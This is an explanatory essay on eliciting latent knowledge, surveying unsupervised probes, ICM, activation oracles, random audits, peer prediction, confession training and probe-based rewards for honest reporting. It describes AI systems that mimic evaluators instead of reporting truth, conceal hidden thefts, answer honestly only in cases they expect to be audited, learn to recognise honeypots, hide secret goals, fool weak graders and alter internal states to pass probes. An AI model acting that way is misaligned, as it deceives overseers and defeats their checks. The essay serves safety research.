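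The examples in the paper's illustration compare how harmless two options are: honesty and lying, or writing correct code and cheating on software tests. Each comparison appears in both orders. If "honesty is more harmless than lying" is labeled true, the pretrained model predicts that "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" is true as well. Labeling both statements false would also be consistent, but the model assigns that a lower probability.

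Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search builds one up gradually:

1. Label a few examples at random, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model considers most likely, given the labels so far.
3. Repair any contradictions this causes, changing earlier labels if necessary.
4. Keep the result if the score has gone up. If it has gone down by an amount Δ, keep it anyway with probability exp(−Δ/*T*).
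5. Lower *T*, so that the search becomes pickier, and return to step 2.

Occasionally accepting a worse result helps the search recover from a bad start. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, final accuracy dropped only moderately.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three tasks. The last column shows results from training on external labels, which were correct for the first two tasks and one person's opinion per example for the third.

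| Task | CCS | ICM | Supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Is this answer true or a popular misconception? | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Which chatbot reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

Wen and colleagues write that they first thought the results were too good to be true. They repeated the experiments with the labels deleted from the files, and one of them reproduced the findings independently with different code. ICM also did well on a task that people do poorly, identifying which of two blog posts was written by a man. People were right 60% of the time and ICM about 80%, the same accuracy as training on correct labels achieved.

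They then used ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it matched an assistant trained with Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code. Another of Anthropic's reward models scored both assistants, so this comparison is better evidence that ICM is useful for training than that it gives access to facts evaluators miss.

To show where ICM fails, Wen and colleagues invented a person who likes poems about the sun. They generated pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and counted that one as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because this preference was not part of the model's idea of a good poem. ICM can find only concepts that are salient, meaning that they already stand out to the model.

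Truth is presumably more salient to a language model than one person's taste in poems, but in ELK the evaluator's opinion may be even more salient. In the example with 1,000 vault cases, labelling every case by what the camera shows is coherent and very easy to predict, while labelling the 80 hidden thefts correctly requires a further inference about the camera. ICM's score favours the correct labels only if the model finds them more natural for the question.

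### The stress tests of February 2026

Canavan and colleagues, including Fabien Roger, who had worked on both ICM and the tampering benchmarks, suspected that earlier tests had been too easy. In the usual datasets, no feature is more salient than truth, true and false examples are about equally common, and every question has a definite answer. Real problems may have none of these advantages, so the researchers built datasets that lacked each in turn.

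They used the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion adjustable numbers, and had the models answer without reasoning first. The methods fell into a few groups:

- Prompting: asking the model directly, or showing it examples with labels that it had produced itself and improved over several rounds. The second version stood in for ICM, which costs much more to run and had given labels of similar accuracy.
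- Unsupervised probes: CCS, and the simpler method that looks for the direction of greatest difference.
- Easy-to-hard generalisation: a probe trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger.
- Combinations: probes trained on both objectives, and ensembles that pooled the scores of many probes.

The researchers compared these with methods that had access to the correct labels.

In the salience test, each maths problem came with two solutions, one right and one wrong. The prompt also included a professor's answer, which matched one of the solutions at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to one solution instead usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually lowered it by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's view stands out more to the model.

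It is less clear that the probes were reading the professor's belief in place of the model's own. A professor's answer is normally evidence, and the model had no information that the researchers had picked this one at random. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore reflect a genuine change in the model's own belief. In those cases the probes would still give wrong answers, but they would be reading the model's belief and not the professor's.

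The professor explanation does not apply to the test on LIAR, a collection of political statements from a fact-checking website. Each statement has one label for whether it is factually correct and another, unrelated label for whether it leans left or right. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method mostly found political leaning. When the prompt asked whether the statement was correct, every method still matched the political labels better than the factual ones, except for ensembles built from the directions of greatest difference. The smaller Llama model may not have known many of the facts, which would explain low accuracy but not why the answers matched the political labels better.

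Imbalanced data had mixed effects. CCS did as well as usual, or better, when every maths solution in its training data was wrong, but worse when every solution was right. In another test, the methods had to spot sequences of computer commands that downloaded and ran malware, after seeing examples of which 99% or 100% were safe. The probe trained on comparing numbers reached an AUROC of 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one, and no other method scored above 0.75. This test is quite relevant to the vault because hidden thefts would probably be rare too.

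The last challenge was questions without a factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political claims about how things ought to be, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, wrong ones very low scores, and political claims scores in between. The researchers calculated

relative confidence = ½ Var(maths scores) / Var(all scores),

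where Var is the variance, a measure of spread, and the two kinds of question have equal weight. The result is near 100% if the political scores all sit in the middle, and 50% if the method is equally confident about both kinds. Every method without access to correct labels came out below 60%, although some ranked the maths solutions well. If a vault AI had no idea what had happened to the diamond, a method like this might still report a firm belief.

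Combining methods and pooling probes helped with some distractions, but not reliably. The study is limited because it did not retrain whole models, as ICM normally does, and because some methods treated the mixture of maths and politics mainly as two different sources of text. The Llama models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026. But truth would not obviously be more salient than people's opinions in a larger model, which would probably represent both better.

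Canavan and colleagues mainly warn that unsupervised methods can fail without anyone noticing. Developers would most want such a method where they have no correct labels, but without those labels they can't measure its accuracy. Suppose they trust one because it does well on maths problems, and use it to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways that people would not notice. If it has instead learned to detect what looks illegal to people, it will miss those cases, and nothing will seem wrong until one of them causes serious harm. In the poem experiment, too, ICM produced a full set of coherent labels, and only checking them against the hidden answers showed that they were useless.

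### Questioning activations in words

A probe usually answers one fixed question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations. The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains some placeholder words followed by a question such as "Is this statement true?" At each placeholder, early in the oracle's own computation, the researchers add an activation from the other model:

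*h′* = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v*/‖*v*‖.

Here *h* is the oracle's own activation, *v* is the one it interprets, and the double bars mean length. The formula rescales *v* to the length of *h*, so activations from different places enter the oracle at a similar strength. The oracle then answers in ordinary language.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples. In some, it answered questions about instructions the other model had received. In others, it classified a text or predicted the words just before or after the activations. They tested it on models trained to keep secrets. One group hinted at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examines the model's internals. For models following hidden instructions they would not reveal, the oracle was right 59% of the time,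 compared with 52%.

These models withhold something they know, so the test is closer to ELK than a quiz about cats would be. Karvonen and colleagues also say that the oracle often guesses wrong and doesn't express doubt. They trained each oracle on the original model before using it on the secret-keeping version. Developers may not have such an earlier copy if a behaviour emerged gradually during the main training.

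*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested released oracles for the Qwen3 models and found their answers too vague to be proved wrong. When asked for details, the oracles gave confident but false ones. Some of their successes could also be explained by what the paper calls text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the other model's input text and answers from that, as anyone with the text could. In the vault, this would mean reconstructing the footage and reporting what it shows.

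*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) showed that one of the disappointing results was mostly a measurement error. In a test of whether a model was being sycophantic, the original oracle was right 50% of the time because it tended to answer "No" to everything. But it leaned further towards "Yes" when "Yes" was correct, so its AUROC, which measures how well it ranked the cases, was 0.83.

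Bauer and colleagues also trained better oracles. They had a language model split another model's written reasoning in two and ask a question about the second half. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first half but plausibly answerable from the activations. With this and other changes, the overall score on their new tests, where zero means chance, rose from 0.24 to 0.44. The oracles gave more specific answers and hallucinated less often, though the researchers say hallucinations are still frequent.

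Asking the same question repeatedly helps filter out bad guesses. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94.3% were right, though this left only 19.4% of the cases. The method works for guesses that vary between attempts, but if an oracle consistently read the evaluator's opinion, all ten attempts would agree on the plausible answer.

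The oracles' training doesn't rule that out. In some of their training examples, they have to judge whether a statement is true, and the answers come from datasets that people made. An oracle that learned to report what people consider true would get these right.

### Whose belief does a probe find?

Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to face the same difficulty. A powerful language model probably also represents the beliefs of political groups, superstitious people and various celebrities. Each set of beliefs may be about as consistent as the model's own, so adding more consistency rules may not help.

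Burns suggested a way round this in 2022. If only a few features in the model behave like truth, researchers could list them all and then identify the model's own belief. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Researchers would also need a way to recognise the right feature. In the vault example, they could look for one that differs from the evaluator's judgement about hidden thefts, but they would need to know about some hidden thefts to do so.

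The best evidence that a method can do more than repeat popular opinion is ICM's score of 90.9% on the test of misconceptions, where the popular answer is often false. However, much of the model's training text probably corrected those same misconceptions, and the test questions are public. A model could do well by representing what educated people believe. That approach would fail on the questions ELK is about, because educated people would be wrong about those too.

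An experiment by Farquhar and colleagues with the same questions points to a further problem. In some prompts, they told the model to interpret each question literally or said that the answers came from a careful Professor Smith. Neither addition contained any facts about the questions, but both made Chinchilla's probes more accurate. The wording should not have mattered if the probes were reading a fixed set of beliefs. They may have been reading the beliefs of whatever character the prompt suggested, or the added wording may have led the model to consider whether the answers were true when it otherwise would not have. The accuracy scores are compatible with either explanation.

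Distinguishing the model's belief, the labeller's opinion and the truth would require cases where they differ in known ways. With yes-or-no questions, at least two of the three must agree, so researchers would need several kinds of case, or questions with more possible answers. Training a model to believe a false claim, as Slocum and colleagues did, could supply some of these cases. A probe that tracks the model's belief would classify the implanted claim as true, but one that tracks the opinion of well-informed people would not. None of the tests described here does this, and it would work only if the implanted belief were stable.

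Mallen and colleagues point out that a method no more accurate than the evaluators can still help if it makes different mistakes. If an evaluator misses 80 thefts, a probe that also misses 80 would help a lot, as long as they are not the same 80. A probe that tracks the evaluator's opinion would miss the same thefts, and its agreement with the evaluator would make everyone more confident that the stolen diamond was safe.

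## Making feedback depend on more than the evaluator's judgement

The theorems about dishonest reporters assume that the reward depends only on what the evaluator can observe. Friedl and colleagues note that developers can sometimes turn a latent variable into an observed one, as Galle did when he saw Neptune through his telescope, though probably never for every fact they care about. Developers may not need to observe every such fact, because checking the truth in some cases can change which answers have the highest expected reward in all of them.

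### Random audits

Suppose the vault's owners can open the building and test the diamond, but only in a random fraction *p* of the 1,000 training cases. In those cases, the right answer earns *w* points. In the others, the answer that matches the evaluator's verdict still earns 1 point. Let *q* be the AI's own probability that a thief has taken the diamond. When the camera shows a diamond, the expected rewards are:

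- for "gone": *pwq*
- for "still there": (1 − *p*) + *pw*(1 − *q*)

Reporting the theft therefore pays better only if

*pw*(2*q* − 1) > 1 − *p*.

If the owners audit a tenth of the cases, *w* must exceed 9 for an AI that is certain of the theft, 18 for one that is 75% sure, and 45 for one that is 60% sure. If audited cases counted no more than the others, the owners would have to audit over half of all cases to persuade even an AI that was certain.

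With *p* = 0.1 and *w* = 10, an honest reporter that knows about every theft would earn 1,828 points on average, and an evaluation simulator would earn 1,820. Christiano and colleagues agree that true labels for cases that fool people would favour the honest reporter. But the honest reporter's lead is small, and an AI that was only fairly sure of a theft would still score best on average by not reporting it.

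The owners could remove this problem by giving no reward in the cases they don't audit. Answering "gone" would then earn more reward on average whenever the AI thought a theft more likely than not. However, they would be training on about 100 cases instead of 1,000, and only about eight of these would be hidden thefts. If hidden thefts were one case in a million, the audits would almost certainly miss them all, and the two reporters would again earn the same reward.

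The calculation also assumes that the AI can't tell which cases the owners will audit. Suppose they check every tenth case and the AI can see the case numbers. A reporter that tells the truth in the checked cases and gives the plausible answer in the rest would earn 1,900 points, more than either of the others. The *p* in the formula is the probability the AI assigns to the owners checking this case. For a fact that nobody can ever check, *p* is zero and no weight is large enough.

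*“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, a 2025 essay, objects more broadly that a penalty for lying is indistinguishable from a penalty for getting caught lying, so the AI may learn to avoid getting caught. Developers sometimes test an AI with a honeypot, a staged opportunity to misbehave. According to the essay, an AI penalised for falling for one mostly learns to recognise honeypots, just as a prisoner punished for several escape attempts would still leave if the guards disappeared.

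The essay is mainly about future systems that learn to plan through reinforcement learning, and it reports no experiments. The worry applies even to perfectly random audits, because a reporter that is always honest gives the same answers throughout training as one that is honest only while an audit is likely enough. They differ once the audits stop, so the owners would have to keep auditing after training, and the AI would have to expect the audits.

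### Evaluators who know more

If developers can't determine the truth, they can try to find an evaluator who knows more. Christiano and colleagues consider taking labels from the person who operates the vault, giving people AI assistants, and having people adopt whatever picture of the world best predicts the footage. For each method, they assume it works as well as anyone could hope, then look for a dishonest reporter that it would fail to rule out.

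Labels from the operator are not enough, because a reporter could simulate a more thorough observer. In training, it would give wrong answers only when the predictor had missed the operator's trick. An honest reporter would also be wrong in those cases, so no training example favours the honest reporter over the simulating one.

AI assistants could teach the operator things that no person knew. Researchers have proposed several ways to train such assistants safely. In debate, for example, AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, and in iterated amplification, people and AIs break a hard task into smaller ones. These methods share the idea of dividing tasks until a person can evaluate the smallest pieces directly.

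Christiano and colleagues assume that all this works, but object that it could take too much computing power. Gradient descent found the predictor's knowledge by adjusting numbers until its forecasts improved, while the assistants would have to reach the same knowledge through steps that people can follow. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might need far more computing power to train. They want a solution that needs only slightly more than training the unsafe system does, because otherwise people may build the unsafe one. With so little extra computing power, the assistants might never learn the trick that the vault AI uses.

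To close this gap, people could use gradient descent to improve their own picture of the world. The proposal, called imitative generalisation, works roughly as follows:

1. Consider the changes that people could make to their Bayes net.
2. Train a model to predict what forecasts people, helped by AI, would make after each change.
3. Search for the change that leads to the best forecasts.
4. Have people use the improved net to operate the vault and label the results.

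However, the net with the best forecasts might contain no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People could then use it to predict footage extremely well but couldn't say what had happened to the diamond. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the computer code for a simulation of our universe. People might work out which parts of the code correspond to familiar objects in perhaps a few years, much faster than they could have discovered the code themselves. But nobody can yet describe how they would recognise the right correspondence for whatever net they were given. Without a way to do so, the owners would again be choosing between reporters whose answers look right, which is why the 2021 report then turned to penalties on the reporter.

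The cost objection matters only if the AI knows more than assisted people can learn on a similar budget. The 2021 report shows this is possible, but gives little evidence of how often it would happen.

### Peer prediction

Audits and better evaluators are both meant to bring the feedback closer to the truth. Economists and statisticians have also designed ways to pay people for answers that nobody will ever be able to check. In peer prediction, people's pay depends on how their answers relate to other people's answers. This drops the theorems' premise that the reward is agreement with one evaluator's verdict.

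The simplest scheme pays people for agreeing, but it can penalize honest reports. Suppose many inspectors each watch a different minute of footage from the vault and say whether they saw a flicker. They all know that there is a 50% chance the camera has been hacked, and that a hacked camera flickers in 40% of minutes and a normal one in 10%. An inspector who sees a flicker should be 80% sure of a hack, but should still expect only 34% of her colleagues to have seen one. If her pay depends on matching a random colleague, she does best to say she saw no flicker.

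Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, removes this problem by asking each person for two things: an answer, and a prediction of how many others will give each answer. The score is

ln(share of people who gave your answer / share that people predicted for it) + a score for the accuracy of your own prediction.

The predicted share is a geometric mean, an average based on multiplying the predictions together. An answer scores well if it is more common than the inspectors predicted. An inspector who saw a flicker predicts that 34% will report one, and an inspector who saw none predicts 22%. If the camera has been hacked, 40% report a flicker and the average prediction is 26.2%, so "flicker" scores ln(0.40/0.262), or about 0.42, and "no flicker" scores about −0.20. If the camera is normal, 10% report a flicker and the average prediction is 23%, so "flicker" scores −0.83 and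 "no flicker" scores 0.16.

An inspector doesn't know which kind of camera it is, so she weighs these scores by her own probabilities. In a large group of honest inspectors, the first part of her score has these expected values:

| What she saw | If she says "flicker" | If she says "no flicker" |
|---|---|---|
| A flicker | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| No flicker | −0.33 | 0.02 |

An honest answer scores higher in both rows, even for the inspector who expects to be in the minority. Her answer hardly affects her prediction score, so that score gives her no reason to lie.

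The scheme seems to work on people. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes surveys in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise those items, and paying participants according to their scores made them answer more truthfully.

### When everyone gives the same answer

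The table assumes that the other inspectors are honest. Under the simple scheme that pays for agreement, every inspector could instead say "no flicker" every time. Their answers would always match, so they would all earn the maximum, and an inspector who honestly reported a flicker would earn nothing. This is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. It pays better than telling the truth, even though the answers contain no information.

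The truth serum gives no reward when everyone says "no flicker" and predicts that everyone will, because the score is then ln(1/1) = 0. Honest inspectors in the example earn an average of about 0.06 on the first part of the score, but when both parts have equal weight, the penalties for inaccurate predictions bring the whole group's total to exactly zero. A group that always says the opposite of what it saw earns as much as an honest one, because swapping the labels loses no information.

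A further difficulty for ELK is that these payments can show that reports share information, but not that the information is about the diamond. If several AIs simulated the same evaluator, their answers would predict one another very well. A perfect camera hack would also leave human inspectors with no evidence of the theft to report, so the peers would have to be AIs that knew about it, and at least some would have to be willing to report it.

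### Peer prediction for language models

Researchers first applied the idea to answers that are likely under a language model. *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models (2023)* reports that choosing "surprisingly likely" answers raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, by up to 24 percentage points. Accuracy improved in most categories of question but not all.

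Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction as a training reward. Several models answer a question, and another model, called the expert, tries to predict one model's answer before and after reading another's. The model whose answer the expert reads earns

log *P*(target's answer | this answer) − log *P*(target's answer).

The expert doesn't need to know whether either answer is right. The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The second round of training restored most of the accuracy lost in the first, although the expert was about 60 times smaller than Llama. Asking a model of the expert's size, or even one with 7 billion parameters, to judge the answers directly worked less well.

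Surprisingly, weak experts were often better at this than strong ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an expert who can nearly solve the problem alone doesn't need the other answer, whereas a weak expert relies on it, so a misleading one hurts it more. They saw the same pattern with the model that Wen and colleagues trained in 2024 to persuade hurried readers, so the result doesn't depend on telling a model to lie.

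The method's weakness also appears in its tests. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, deceptive answers scored better than honest ones once two or more participants were deceptive. A much smaller expert did better, but its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80), hardly at all in the humanities (0.02), and negatively in general knowledge. The training experiment started from a model that researchers had recently made dishonest, with honest copies available as peers. In ELK, by contrast, the ordinary training that produced one evaluation simulator would probably have produced the same fault in its copies.

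Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the truth serum itself, with a single model supplying all of the group's responses. The model saw each true-or-false question alongside a user's opinion and wrote 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction of how many people would say "true". Training then made the highest-scoring responses more likely, without using an answer key.

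On 100 test questions, the small model SmolLM3-3B changed its answer in response to a user's stated opinion 23% of the time before training and 4% of the time after. Its accuracy when users stated an opinion rose from 80% to 93%. A simple alternative with correct labels reduced the rate of changed answers to 1%, using roughly one-eightieth of the computation. Of four other models tested on these questions, only one became clearly less sycophantic.

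Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in a large enough group, a sycophantic answer scores lower on average than an honest one, but not that training will remove the sycophancy. In two runs, the model settled on one answer to everything, so it answered the same way whether or not the user had stated an opinion. When all 64 responses agree, they all score zero, so training has no response to reinforce. Rewarding only the predictions reduced sycophancy nearly as much as using the full score, which the theory can't explain.

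The reward favours what the model believes, even when that belief is wrong. This would be a drawback in most applications, but it is the goal of ELK. However, the method works only if the 64 responses disagree and some of them report the model's real opinion. A consistent evaluation simulator would give the plausible answer every time, so the method would not correct it.

### Describing the evaluator in the prompt

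Developers can also leave a flawed evaluator in charge of the reward and tell the AI about its flaws. The reward then still depends on the evaluator, but the AI can observe how the evaluator's standards change from case to case, and so might learn to separate them from the truth. Harris and colleagues tested this on addition problems with the "suggestible" evaluator described earlier. With suggestibility *s* written as a fraction, the basic reward was:

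- if the user was wrong: 1 for disagreeing, *s* for agreeing
- if the user was right: 0 for disagreeing, and the larger of 1 and *s* for agreeing

In training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. If the values were evenly spread, a model that couldn't see *s* would average 1 point for either response to a wrong answer, so the reward wouldn't favor disagreeing. A model that could see *s* would score highest by disagreeing whenever *s* was below 1.

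Correct descriptions cut agreement with wrong answers from 47.9% to 21.6%, but three of the nine runs failed, so a developer who trained only once would have had a one-in-three chance of failure. Models trained with shuffled descriptions agreed with wrong answers 47.6% of the time, which shows that adding text to the prompt was not enough.

Harris and colleagues also trained a model on political articles with progressive or conservative slants, each labelled with its slant. When asked for unbiased writing, this model was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without labels. The original model, which was not trained on the articles, scored 82.0%. The labels therefore prevented a little under half of the drop caused by training on biased articles.

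The arithmetic experiment is easier than ELK because a program with the correct sums calculated the reward, and for half the range of *s* that reward favoured the truth. In ELK's vault example, no evaluator would reward an AI for reporting a camera hack that was too good to detect. Developers could describe an ideal evaluator who sees everything, but a system that had learned to simulate evaluators might simulate a very careful person instead.

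### Separately rewarded confessions

An AI that has cut corners may hide this because admitting it would lower its reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove this incentive. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession that lists the instructions the answer should have followed and says whether it followed them. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

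In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model labels its sentences "(12)" and "(18)", but the counts are wrong. In its confession, it admits that it did not follow the instruction.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure depends partly on how often the model misbehaved. If it had misbehaved in a fifth of cases, for instance, it would have failed to confess to about a fifth of its misbehaviour.

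A more informative experiment used a weak model to grade both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to fool the grader with its main answers, so their scores rose while their real accuracy fell. Its confessions became more accurate, and eventually it admitted nearly every failure. OpenAI thinks this happened because telling the truth, with evidence, is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that will satisfy a judge.

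It is less clear that the training made the model more honest. The original model already confessed fairly well when asked, and its confessions contained no deliberate omissions either. The tests gave it reasons to misbehave but no obvious reason to lie about it afterwards. If it would have confessed anyway, training had little dishonesty to correct, and the improvement may have come from longer and more thorough reports. A stronger test would start with a model that lies when asked to confess.

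In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) ran a test closer to this. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been right. They then gave it long tasks with a secret goal, such as sending the user a suspicious link, and told it to keep the goal confidential. The original model always denied having a hidden goal. The trained model admitted it so reliably that the researchers could detect hidden goals with an F1 score of 0.98. Missed cases and false alarms both lower this score, which has a maximum of 1.

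The training examples contained nothing about secret goals, so this is good evidence that a habit of admitting errors can generalize well beyond the cases used to train it. But the secret goal was written in the model's instructions, so a system that simulated a judge with access to those instructions would have admitted it too.

In the vault example, a judge must also evaluate the confession. If a perfect hack has fooled that judge, a confession that the diamond is gone may look like an error. A confession can still change the verdict by pointing the judge to evidence, but only if the theft left a trace somewhere, however obscure.

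### Truth as a cause of what people say

Bengio and colleagues would remove the evaluator's reward and have the AI learn by explaining data. Their design, Scientist AI, treats the truth of a claim, such as "this code is correct", as one possible explanation of why someone made the claim.

Suppose engineers approve 90% of correct programs and 30% of faulty ones, and half of all programs are correct. If three engineers judge a program independently and all approve it, it is correct with probability 0.9³/(0.9³ + 0.3³), or about 96%. If they all share the same blind spots, so that their approvals count as only one, the probability is 75%. A system looking for good explanations would benefit from learning about those shared blind spots, whereas a system rewarded for matching the engineers would only have to reproduce them.

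If a fault is so subtle that engineers approve faulty and correct programs equally often, their approval provides no evidence about it, and the probability that the program is correct stays at 50%. The system would need other data, such as a record of the program crashing. Such data also helps determine what "this code is correct" means. Without it, the phrase might come to mean something closer to "competent engineers would approve this code", which would fit the approvals just as well.

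The design's two main parts are an Explainer, which proposes statements that might bear on a question, somewhat like the steps of an argument, and a Predictor, which assigns each statement a probability. The final answer depends on these probabilities, so a convincing argument that doesn't support its conclusion should create inconsistencies that training penalises.

Bengio and colleagues also forbid using the consequences of the system's answers in training. Developers may not reward a version of the Predictor because people liked its forecasts, or choose between versions by how well their forecasts turned out after release. The Predictor can still forecast what would happen if somebody acted on its answer. A separate safety check uses such forecasts before releasing an answer, and withholds the answer if releasing it seems to raise the probability of harm too much compared with giving no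 answer.

They argue that an untruthful Predictor would have to make many coordinated errors to get a harmful plan past these checks. They bound the probability that training produces a dangerous one by

*C* × *R*,

where *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with a similar training score, before training favours any of them. *C* measures how much training might accidentally increase that share. The inequality is useful only if both numbers are small enough. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect this but don't measure either one, and they set out requirements for the system that rewrites the data rather than a finished method.

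Their argument concerns coordinated harm, while ELK also covers a single false answer about a diamond. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems like Scientist AI. Removing the evaluator's reward takes away the direct incentive to copy predictable mistakes, but the design still depends on the assumption that training will favour facts as explanations.

### Rewarding internal states and visible reasoning

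The essay on scheming calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on an AI's visible actions and the state of the world. The alternative also depends on what happens inside the AI. The essay suggests that human social instincts work partly this way, with the brain reading its own internal states, but it does not offer a design for a machine.

For the vault, developers could attach a probe that reads whether the AI represents the diamond as gone. They could then give 1 point for matching the evaluator's verdict and 2 more for an answer that matches the probe. Unlike a reward based only on behaviour, this would distinguish two systems that gave the same answer for different internal reasons. After a hidden theft, the possible rewards would be:

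| The AI's answer | The probe's reading | Points for the verdict | Points for the probe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Gone" | Gone | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| "Still there" | Gone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Still there" | Still there | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Honesty now scores higher than ordinary evaluation simulation. But a system that gives the plausible answer and also changes its internal state to satisfy the probe scores highest. It could still store information about the theft in a form that the probe doesn't detect. Gradient descent could find this solution without the AI planning anything, because it adjusts the same internal numbers that produce the probe's readings.

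Dropping the points for the verdict would remove the advantage of the last row, but "still there" would then tie with "gone" whenever the AI's internal state changed to match. Developers could also freeze the predictor and train only the reporter, so that training could not change what the probe reads. They would then rely entirely on the probe, which might have learned to read the evaluator's opinion. In that case, the reward would train the reporter to repeat that opinion more consistently.

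Developers have tried a milder version of this. Mytsyk and colleagues cite work by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman, who used a probe to find signs of sycophancy inside a reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and lowered the scores accordingly. This reduced sycophancy. The probe read the reward model rather than the model being trained, which makes its readings harder to change directly. But the trained model could still learn to write answers that passed the probe's check without being honest.

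A reward that depends on a language model's written reasoning is still within the scope of the theorem about behavioural feedback, because written reasoning is part of the model's behaviour. Mytsyk and colleagues found that their models often argued for one conclusion and then gave the opposite answer on the last line. Rewarding answers that agree with the reasoning would make this less common, but it could do so either by making the answers more honest or by teaching the model to write reasoning that supports the plausible answer.

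The safest use of a dishonesty detector may be to keep it out of the reward and use it only to check finished models. That removes the direct pressure to deceive it, but some pressure returns if developers keep retraining until a model passes. Suppose a detector catches 90% of dishonest models and never flags an honest one. If half of all training runs produce a dishonest model, about 9% of the models that pass are dishonest. If only one run in a hundred produces an honest model, about 91% of those that pass are dishonest, so developers who retrain until a model passes will usually end up with one that the detector missed.
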